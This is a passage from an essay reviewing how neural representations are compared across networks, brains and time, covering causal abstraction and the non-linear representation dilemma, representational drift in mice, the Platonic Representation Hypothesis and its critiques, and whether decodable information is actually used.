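In the simplest case, one system's table depends on the straight-line distance between inputs and the other's on the angle between them. The inputs form two clusters of 50 points. When the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they are far apart in both distance and angle, so the tables correlate strongly. When the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still about 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed.

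They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, with 5,000 training images per category. One network learned from the ordinary photographs, and another from copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. The second network classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance without it. On images with the pixel, its distance table matched the first network's about as well as another normally trained network's would. The match was much worse when they chose positions unrelated to the first network's distances.

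Dujmović and colleagues found that the same method worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image, positioned so that the distances between patches reflected the distances between the monkeys' responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on natural images did.

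To address the objection that such convenient positions would not arise by accident, the researchers placed pixels by hand using only the hierarchy of categories in a well-known image set, not the brain data. They put pixels for animate things near one another, pixels for faces near one another, and so on. Averaged over five arrangements, networks that relied on these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while networks that relied on randomly placed pixels did worse. Real features may well follow the same hierarchy, because cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane.

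However, the monkeys and people had seen the original images, and the match was poor unless the networks saw images with the added pixels or patches. The experiments show that a matching table doesn't identify the feature behind it, but not that published matches between networks and brains come from such shortcuts. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using more varied images and running experiments that separate the competing features.

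Someone who thinks representations get their content entirely from their relations to one another could accept that the pixel network and the ordinary network represent the categories alike. But this would be a strange claim about what a network represents, because it would be true for images with the pixel and false for the same images without it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions may allow a stricter comparison, because they test how a system uses its internal states as well as how those states are arranged. *Causal abstraction* uses interventions to check whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

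In one task with four items, the answer is "true" if the statements "the first two items match" and "the last two items match" are both true or both false. One algorithm works out each statement separately and then compares them. For the input A, A, B, C, the first statement is true and the second is false, so the answer is "false". Replacing the algorithm's value for the first statement with its value from another input, A, B, C, C, where it is false, makes both values false, so the answer becomes "true".

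The experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the network using an *alignment map* φ, a reversible recoding that turns an activation h into new coordinates, z = φ(h). The experimenter assigns some of those coordinates to the first statement, replaces them with their values from the other input, applies φ⁻¹ to recover an ordinary activation, and runs the remaining layers. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search adjusts φ to maximize this percentage.

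If φ changes nothing, each variable must occupy its own neurons. If φ is a rotation, a variable can occupy directions in the activation, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. The definition of causal abstraction itself doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, given five assumptions:

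1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption for the last token's activation in transformers. Sutter and colleagues separately proved it for a whole layer's activations in transformers with random parameters.

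Roughly, because every activation identifies its input, φ can act as a lookup table that finds the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and stores it in one coordinate. The other coordinates keep enough information to recover everything else. After a swap, the variable comes from one input and the rest from another. No real input usually produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The network then passes the test because the map carries out the algorithm.

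The experiments showed that such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the task with four items, which it solved more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the two statements had become hard to find there. With a more powerful nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most powerful map also scored over 80% on a network with random parameters.

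They repeated this with Pythia, a family of language models, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned and names the other one. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random parameters and also did well on trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. A trained model with 410 million parameters can do it, but only began to learn it about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

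The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. For the task with four items, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Their map's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance level. It could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for the lookup table that the theorem describes.

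The dilemma in their title is that restricting φ to linear maps assumes how the network stores information, while allowing every map makes success meaningless. They found no principled restriction in between.

### New inputs and weaker maps

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. In the main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from the fitting sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, even the nonlinear map failed on the model with random parameters. It was still perfect on the trained model, and a linear map did reasonably well there too. This is the best reply to the dilemma so far, because it separates a trained network from an untrained one without assuming that the network is linear. But the result depends on what counts as new, since new sentences with old names weren't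 enough to separate the two networks.

Another reply is to limit which maps are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although some variables take up several dimensions. This is only weak support for requiring linear maps, because most researchers have searched with linear maps and would have missed a nonlinear variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Such a map can't magnify a difference of 0.001 between two activations, which is too small to affect the next layer, into a difference of 1.

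*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a linear map can mislead by joining two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose a language model has a unit g that is 2 when the subject of a sentence is a woman and −2 when it is a man, and no later layer uses this unit. A second quantity n controls the verb, giving "are" when positive and "is" when negative. For one woman or one man, n is −1, so the model correctly outputs "is" for both.

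| | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | is |
| "The man", after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap uses the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between g and n. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0), and its component along v is (2, 2). Adding this to (−2, −1) gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". The model never uses g, but the swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose a plural verb. Unlike the leftover unit in the earlier patching example, n is a quantity the model always uses.

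Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition in trained models. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful account of a network must pass an intervention test, but that passing is not sufficient. New sentences wouldn't expose the mistake in my example, because g would mark gender in those too. The model's ordinary behaviour would expose it, because the model writes "the woman is".

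*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not always show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables also requires assigning a separate part of the network to each one.

### Structure that survives every smooth recoding

In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, John Wentworth proposes that instead of looking for the right restriction on recodings, we allow every smooth, reversible change of coordinates in every layer, with the next layer adjusted to undo it. A finding about a network would then count only if it held in all coordinate systems.

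If a layer of 512 numbers affects the next layer only through a bottleneck, a summary of 22 numbers, no reversible recoding of either layer can change the size of that bottleneck. A researcher can look for such bottlenecks by measuring how small changes in one layer affect the next and counting the independent directions of the effect. Philipona and colleagues' method for finding the dimensions of space also relied on counts that recoding doesn't change.

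When the values are discrete, relabelling the inputs also preserves how many of them lead to each output. If a function sends three of five inputs to one output and two to another, relabelling can't turn it into one that sends four to one output and one to the other. Smooth recodings of continuous activations similarly preserve topology. If the activations that lead to a given output form a circle, they will still form a closed loop after the recoding.

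The proposal discards distances and the difference between linear and nonlinear features. It also discards *sparsity*, the property of having only a few active units or connections at a time, because some coordinate system can make any layer's function sparse. Wentworth particularly regrets losing sparsity. He guesses that bottlenecks would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and that topology would add a small amount more.

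Even more is lost when the set of stimuli is finite. In a space of two or more dimensions, a smooth reversible map can move any seven points to any other seven. If a researcher has only one activation for each day of the week, these maps preserve only the number of days, not their circular order, which is Newman's result again. The order is preserved only if the activations between the days fill in a continuous loop.

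Wentworth therefore considers where a restriction might come from. It could come from the data, since scrambling an image separates neighbouring pixels, or from how training works. He finds it most promising to exclude coordinate systems that would change completely after a tiny change in the network's parameters. A commenter suggests the architecture instead, because many networks apply a fixed nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special status. Wentworth replies that this picks out a preferred set of axes only if one has already ruled out nonlinear recodings.

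### Letting the reader decide

The most defensible restriction comes from the part of the system that reads the activity. If the next stage begins with weighted sums, Wh, it can absorb any invertible linear recoding A by changing its weights, because

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

A stretch or rotation then makes no difference to what the stage can compute, although undoing an extreme stretch may require much larger weights, which would also amplify any noise added after the recoding. The stage needs extra layers to undo an arbitrary scrambling.

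Fewer recodings are permitted where a nonlinear function is applied before the next stage can reverse them. A rotation that is harmless elsewhere in the network can change the result there. For example, many networks set negative values to zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If someone rotates (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), applies the function and rotates back, the result is (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers is still permitted, because the next stage can reverse either change after the function is applied.

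This suggests an experiment for artificial networks. A researcher could recode the activations of one layer, freeze everything except the stage that reads them, and count how many training examples that stage needs to restore the network's original performance. If it needs very few, the recoding has preserved what the stage can use. If it needs as many as it would when trained from scratch, the recoding has destroyed the useful format, even if all the information is still there. Results in between would be a matter of degree, and the researcher would have to say how much relearning is acceptable before comparing two systems.

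## Whether structure survives across time, individuals and models

Something like this recoding seems to happen naturally in living brains. A neuron's response to the same stimulus can change over a few weeks, and whatever uses its output must then either relearn or rely on something that has stayed the same. If preserved structure represents the stimulus, the relations among responses should last even as the neurons that carry them change. The same relations should also appear in other animals and in artificial networks that deal with the same world.

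### Neurons that change their responses

In a 2021 study, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues followed single neurons for weeks in the piriform cortex of mice, the main cortical area for smell. On any one day, the population response distinguished the odours. But the accuracy of a linear decoder fitted on the first day had fallen nearly to chance by day 32, and teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise the responses to it. Neuroscientists call this slow change in responses *representational drift*.

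Laura Driscoll and colleagues had found something similar in 2017, when they followed neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month as the mice performed a familiar virtual maze task. Each cell's relation to the task was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, so different cells carried the information about the mouse's location at different times. The population's statistical properties were similar every day.

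On the information view, drifting activity still represents the odour, since a decoder refitted each day can recover it. Drift is a problem for the invariance view if the date counts as a nuisance variable. A reader with fixed weights would have stopped recovering the odours within about a month, though mice don't forget familiar smells that quickly.

Not all representations drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses to odours in the bulb, one stage before the piriform cortex, stayed fairly stable over six months, both in single neurons and in the population. This is surprising because the bulb gains new neurons throughout life, and *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* sets out to explain it. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural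 code in the human insula* found that, in people, a decoder for taste did worse when its training and test data came from different days. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.044), and there was no significant drop for odours.

*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* contrasts two possible causes of drift. If synapses change at random, regardless of experience, responses should drift in no particular direction. If experience changes the synapses, the drift should reflect that experience. Smelling an odour every day halves the rate at which piriform responses to it drift, which suggests that experience plays a role, but some studies of place cells found that experience made responses less stable. Barrios Morales (2024), in *The Dynamics of Neural Codes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reproduced the piriform results, including the effect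 of frequent exposure, in a simulated olfactory cortex with changeable synapses.

A fixed decoder can fail even when drift preserves all the distances between responses. The earlier responses to three tones, (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4), have the same distances as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). For the first set, a decoder that multiplies the second neuron's response by 1.25 correctly places the tones at 0, 1 and 3 octaves. If the responses drift to the second set, the same decoder gives 0 for every tone. To find out whether drift destroys structure, a researcher therefore has to compare distance tables from different days rather than rely on the failure of an old decoder.

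There is evidence that the structure of odour representations recurs across animals. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an experiment, published in 2020, in which Stan Pashkovski and colleagues recorded several hundred piriform neurons at once in mice. They found that chemically similar odours evoked similar population responses, and that the arrangement of these responses was similar from one mouse to another. This similarity between mice doesn't show that the arrangement in one mouse lasts for a month.

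### Aligning days and animals

The longest recordings come from the parts of the cortex that control movement. In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had made the same reaching movements for up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, and decoders fitted directly to those neurons became much less accurate. The researchers then reduced each day's activity to a few patterns shared by many neurons and used canonical correlation analysis to align these patterns across days. After alignment, the patterns followed much the same course throughout the recordings, and a decoder fitted on one day could predict movements on another.

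In 2023 Mostafa Safaie and colleagues extended the method to different animals. After alignment, decoders fitted to one monkey could predict another monkey's movements, and mice gave similar results. The match between monkeys also held while they were planning a reach, before moving.

Alignment requires the researcher to match moments across recordings, pairing the start of a rightward reach on day 1 with the start of a rightward reach on day 300, and so on through the movement. Neurons that receive input from the motor cortex don't have these pairings, though they might get equivalent information from the success or failure of each reach.

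Canonical correlation also limits what can count as preserved. It ignores unequal stretching, so responses from two days can align perfectly even if those to reaches that differ only in height are three times as far apart on the second day.

Shared behaviour may also explain some of the alignment, because any two signals that follow the hand through the same reaches will align to some extent, including signals from the muscles. The match during planning makes this explanation less likely, since the hand was still. Gallego and colleagues' result is also limited evidence about drift, because electrodes that shift in the tissue will pick up new neurons even if no neuron has changed its response. It does show that the structure doesn't depend on which neurons the electrodes happened to sample.

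### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Artificial networks can be compared even when they have never received the same kind of input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data, objectives and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and large networks are hypothesized to recover the same world from either.

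Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. A bigger network is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. And deep networks tend to learn simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. The world is a series of discrete events, and each sense gives every event its own distinct observation. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If f(a) is the network's activation for observation a, and P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together, then ideal training gives

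f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where c is a constant. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is log 4 ≈ 1.39, whether the network sees photographs or reads words. The squared distance between two activations is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so the constant cancels out. The two networks therefore agree on every distance.

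Real senses don't give one observation per event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a related theorem for networks that learn by predicting one view of something from another. Two such networks, each trained on a different sense, learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. This condition may explain why language models only partly match vision models, since neighbouring words and neighbouring views of a scene are different kinds of pair.

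To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model the captions. For each item i, let Nᴬ(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours among the pictures' activations, and Nᴮ(i) the set among the captions' activations. Neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

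where n is the number of items and Huh and colleagues set k to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with vision models. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a great deal left to explain.

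### Scores that rise by chance

An overlap of 0.16 is far above chance. If the two systems' sets of k neighbours were unrelated, each neighbour in one set would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other, so the expected overlap would be 10/1,023 ≈ 0.01. This chance baseline is the same for every pair of models.

Other measures have baselines that vary between models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models can look more alike for no good reason. The first is width, the number of values in an activation. With a limited number of items, activations with more dimensions offer more chance correlations, and measures such as linear CKA add these up. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for CKA when the items are paired at random:

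expected CKA = √(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two systems' activations vary. With 1,024 items, unrelated systems would score about 0.10 if each had 100 effective dimensions, and about 0.29 if each had 300.

The second problem is that deeper models tend to get higher reported scores by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

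Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again take the best score over all pairs of layers. Many repetitions show which scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and s is the score with the right captions, then

corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

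A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no agreement after correction, which suggests that the models share neighbours but not the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

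### Coarse neighbours and fine ones

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarser than it looks. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the other vehicles. With millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the set from which the neighbours come.

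| Items to choose from | Overlap, 10 neighbours | Overlap, 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means a picture and its caption share even one of their ten nearest neighbours less than a tenth of the time. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was scaled to 1% of the items in the set. Vision and language models therefore represent similar broad categories but differ in how they arrange the items within them.

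Poor captions can't explain all of the disagreement between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in 1,000 categories. Agreement with vision models stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by the correlation between distance tables, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. Language models from different families agreed closely with one another about the order of items within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so this fine structure isn't noise either.

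Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with ability did not continue in recent language models. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, these models matched vision models less well than the older models' trend predicted. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap with a vision model and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions. It was 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

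This restores support for the trend but not for the stronger claim. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, so they measured the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. Their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than some models trained to match pictures with text. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5.

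### Disagreement about the criteria

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on distances. A fair comparison would change only one of these. The paper therefore uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. This score covers the whole set without requiring the links to have the same lengths.

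After correction by shuffling, this score also rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared link when its lengths in the two models, d and d′, differed:

credit = exp(−|log d − log d′| / t)

A smaller t makes the test stricter. With t = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model gets a credit of 0.39. At that setting, 39% of the original agreement remained for neighbours and 35% for trees. With t = 0.01, only 5.8% and 5.5% remained, and the rise with model size had largely flattened. The flattening is more important than the lower agreement, since a stricter test inevitably reduces agreement. Even a 10% difference can matter, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal, so a small change can reorder many neighbours.

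You et al. conclude that models converge on both local relations and relations across the whole set. Shi et al. show that the tree is weak evidence for the latter because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict in nearly all pairs, but Shi et al. could not establish that they increased with model size.

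More broadly, they argue that the earlier studies used criteria of different strength. Models that agree on every distance must agree on the order of the distances, and models that agree on the order must have the same neighbours and the same tree. The reverse does not hold. Huh and colleagues claimed something close to agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion, but their main evidence was neighbour overlap, which is much weaker.

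Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence against global convergence. The shuffling correction subtracts a threshold from the score and rescales the result so that the maximum stays at 1. For CKA, that threshold rises with the effective number of dimensions. Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large models score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large models now look less alike than the small ones. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models, using the best pair of layers as Gröger and colleagues had. On this measure, 1 means that every larger model scored higher, and −1 means that every larger model scored lower.

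| Language-model family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead used one layer chosen in advance, in the middle or at the end of each model, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open. That seems right, but their results don't strongly support convergence either. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and for BLOOMZ, scaling the activations differently before the comparison changed the middle-layer trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

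Shi and colleagues disagree less with Koepke and colleagues than their framing suggests. They attribute the lower overlap in larger sets at least partly to the ten nearest neighbours being closer to the item, and Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set precisely to test agreement at shorter distances. In Shi and colleagues' own test, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, while the overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting points hardly changed.

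Vision and language models differ in which items they place closer together, as well as in the scale of their distances. If only the scale differed, a rising curve would convert one model's distances into the other's, as it converts hertz into octaves. Shi and colleagues fitted the best straight line between the two sets of squared distances, then allowed any rising curve. The curve explained almost nothing more (a median of about 0.1% or less).

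Two networks can represent the same inputs equally well and still differ in the distances between their representations, because the next layer's weights can compensate for a linear recoding that changes those distances. Whether they differ can depend on how they were trained. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their input, starting from different random parameters. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs of runs had closely matching distances, even with unlimited data. With the penalty, the distances matched reliably once the runs had about 4,000 examples.

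### Translating without paired examples

All these comparisons depend on knowing which caption belongs to which picture. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, a method that relates text models to each other without such matched pairs. It works on *embeddings*, the activations that a text model produces to summarise a whole passage. Given embeddings from model A and embeddings of different texts from model B, it learns to turn A's embeddings into B's.

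One network translates embeddings from A to B through a shared intermediate space, and another translates them back. Training pushes the translations to be hard to distinguish from genuine B embeddings, to return to the original embedding when translated back, and to keep the distances between passages roughly the same. It never uses information about which embeddings from A and B belong to the same text.

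For the best pairs of models, the translated embedding had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with model B's own embedding (1 means the same direction). In some cases the method correctly matched every one of more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings. It worked less well with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together. In a later test, Guy Dar found that the original procedure needed a lot of computation and was unstable, and got similar or better results with a simpler method whose final map is linear.

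This is strong evidence of shared structure, because arbitrary codes for the same texts would have no common structure for the method to match. The method still assumes that both collections have a similar mix of texts, and that the structure is irregular enough for the collections to line up in only one way. Tones spaced evenly along a line, for example, would line up equally well in reverse.

Text models also have much more in common with each other than with vision models. Koepke and colleagues point out that blind matching of pictures with words has so far worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 object categories, and argue that such results don't scale to realistic data. If models share only coarse structure, blind matching should work for categories but fail for individual pictures.

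Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used paired words to test whether the shared structure affects what models do. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one language model's directions to another's, then tested it on 300 others. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's activations steered it towards the right words 92% as effectively as adding directions from the best linear map.

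The rotation also worked between a language model trained only on text and a model that answers questions about pictures. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the second model's activations for a photograph of a dog. The model then identified the animal as an elephant. They got related results with image classifiers that had never been trained on text, although people could name the classifiers' categories.

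The models' outputs don't guarantee that a rotation will be enough to align their representations, since later layers could undo an unequal stretch as easily as a rotation. Training seems to favour some coordinates over others. But each direction corresponds to an output that people had already named, so the result shows that the directions for producing "dog" and "elephant" are arranged similarly across models. It is little evidence about fine differences between one dog and another.

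### What agreement does not show

Two networks can have the same structure because they share a mistake, a shortcut or a source of data, so a match between them does not by itself show that either represents the stimulus. The network that relied on added pixels, for instance, matched monkeys' visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Landau and Keren make this objection to the Platonic hypothesis. They accept that models may develop similar and useful structures, but deny that this shows what the structures represent, because similarity alone doesn't solve the disjunction problem. They also think Gröger and colleagues' results illustrate that problem. This goes too far, because the shuffling correction tests whether two systems are similar at all, whereas the disjunction problem remains even when they match perfectly.

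Landau and Keren ask for further evidence about content. Researchers would have to identify the internal states that carry it, show how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace how later parts of the model use them. Murphy and Brostow's steering is a step towards tracing that use.

A better test of convergence would fix the layers, the scaling of the activations and the share of items that count as neighbours before anyone computed a score. It would use detailed captions and families of vision and language models that come in many sizes. Comparing two models of the same kind would show how much agreement to expect. If the corrected agreement on distances rose towards that level as both the vision and language models grew, Huh and colleagues would have good evidence for their strongest claim. If only the agreement on broad categories rose, Koepke and colleagues'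 description would fit better.

Even the first result would leave open whether the models had converged on the world or on what people choose to photograph and write about. Cases where the world differs from people's records of it would help to decide. For example, people write about black sheep far more than their numbers would suggest, because nobody needs to mention that a sheep is white. A vision model would presumably still place the typical sheep closer to white things. If larger language models did too, the agreement would be better evidence that they had learned what sheep are like, and not only how people write about them.

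## Whether information that can be read out is used

Two networks can arrange their activations in the same way, and a decoder can recover the same feature from both, even if neither network uses that feature. On the information view, both networks still represent it. People who require use want to see what happens when someone changes the activity. The two sides would rarely disagree in practice if brains and networks used nearly everything that a decoder can find in them.

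A brain doesn't always have a reason to use the information that can be read out of it. Baker and colleagues describe a rat looking for food in a maze. A decoder might recover the texture of the walls from the rat's brain, but the texture doesn't help the rat find food. It becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a good place to climb out. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* calls what an experimenter can decode "potential information" and what the cortex receives "actual information".

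### Patterns that follow performance

In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher looked for signs that the brain uses information that can be read out, without intervening in its activity. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. People sorted objects into visually distinct categories, in a task hard enough for them to make mistakes. The pattern of activity across voxels distinguished the categories in the retinotopic cortex (early visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field) and in the lateral occipital complex (a later region that responds to objects). The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the lateral occipital complex.

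If people rely on a pattern of brain activity to choose an answer, they should make more mistakes when the pattern is weak. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher found this relationship in a later visual region but not in retinotopic cortex, and concluded that the brain reads out only some decodable patterns to perform the task. But a lapse of attention could weaken a pattern and separately cause a mistake. The result also doesn't show that the task bypasses retinotopic cortex, which supplies most of the later region's visual input. The retinotopic pattern may have been clear on every trial, with the mistakes arising at a later stage of processing.

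The link with performance also varied within the object region, holding in the back part, called LO, but not in the posterior fusiform part. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* found the opposite for people's judgements of how alike shapes looked, which matched activity patterns in the posterior fusiform part but not in LO. The shapes in that experiment differed only subtly, so LO may matter more for broad categories and the posterior fusiform part for fine comparisons. A pattern that has no link with performance on one task may still have one on another.

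### Silencing two areas of the monkey brain

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, silenced two brain areas in two monkeys that were judging motion. The monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the direction of motion. One area was MT, where electrical stimulation can bias such reports. The other was the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex. LIP neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as the monkey watches, and do so faster when the motion is stronger, as one would expect if they add up evidence until the monkey can decide.

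Researchers measure how closely a neuron's firing follows the monkey's decisions by comparing trials that had the same stimulus but ended in different choices. The *choice probability* is the probability that the neuron fired more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. Suppose a neuron fired 12, 15 and 20 spikes before three leftward choices, and 10, 14 and 16 before three rightward ones. The leftward count is higher in 6 of the 9 possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A neuron unrelated to the choice would have a choice probability of 0.5.

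Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells but not the fibres passing between them. They measured sensitivity by how steeply the monkeys' choices changed with the strength of the motion.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

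LIP was a much better area to record from for predicting the monkeys' decisions, yet silencing it hardly affected them. Silencing LIP also didn't make the monkeys rely more on the early or late part of the motion, which might have happened if they had become worse at adding up evidence.

Electrode recordings next to the injection site showed that the neurons had stopped firing. In the MT sessions, performance recovered when the experimenters moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. The LIP injections did affect another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

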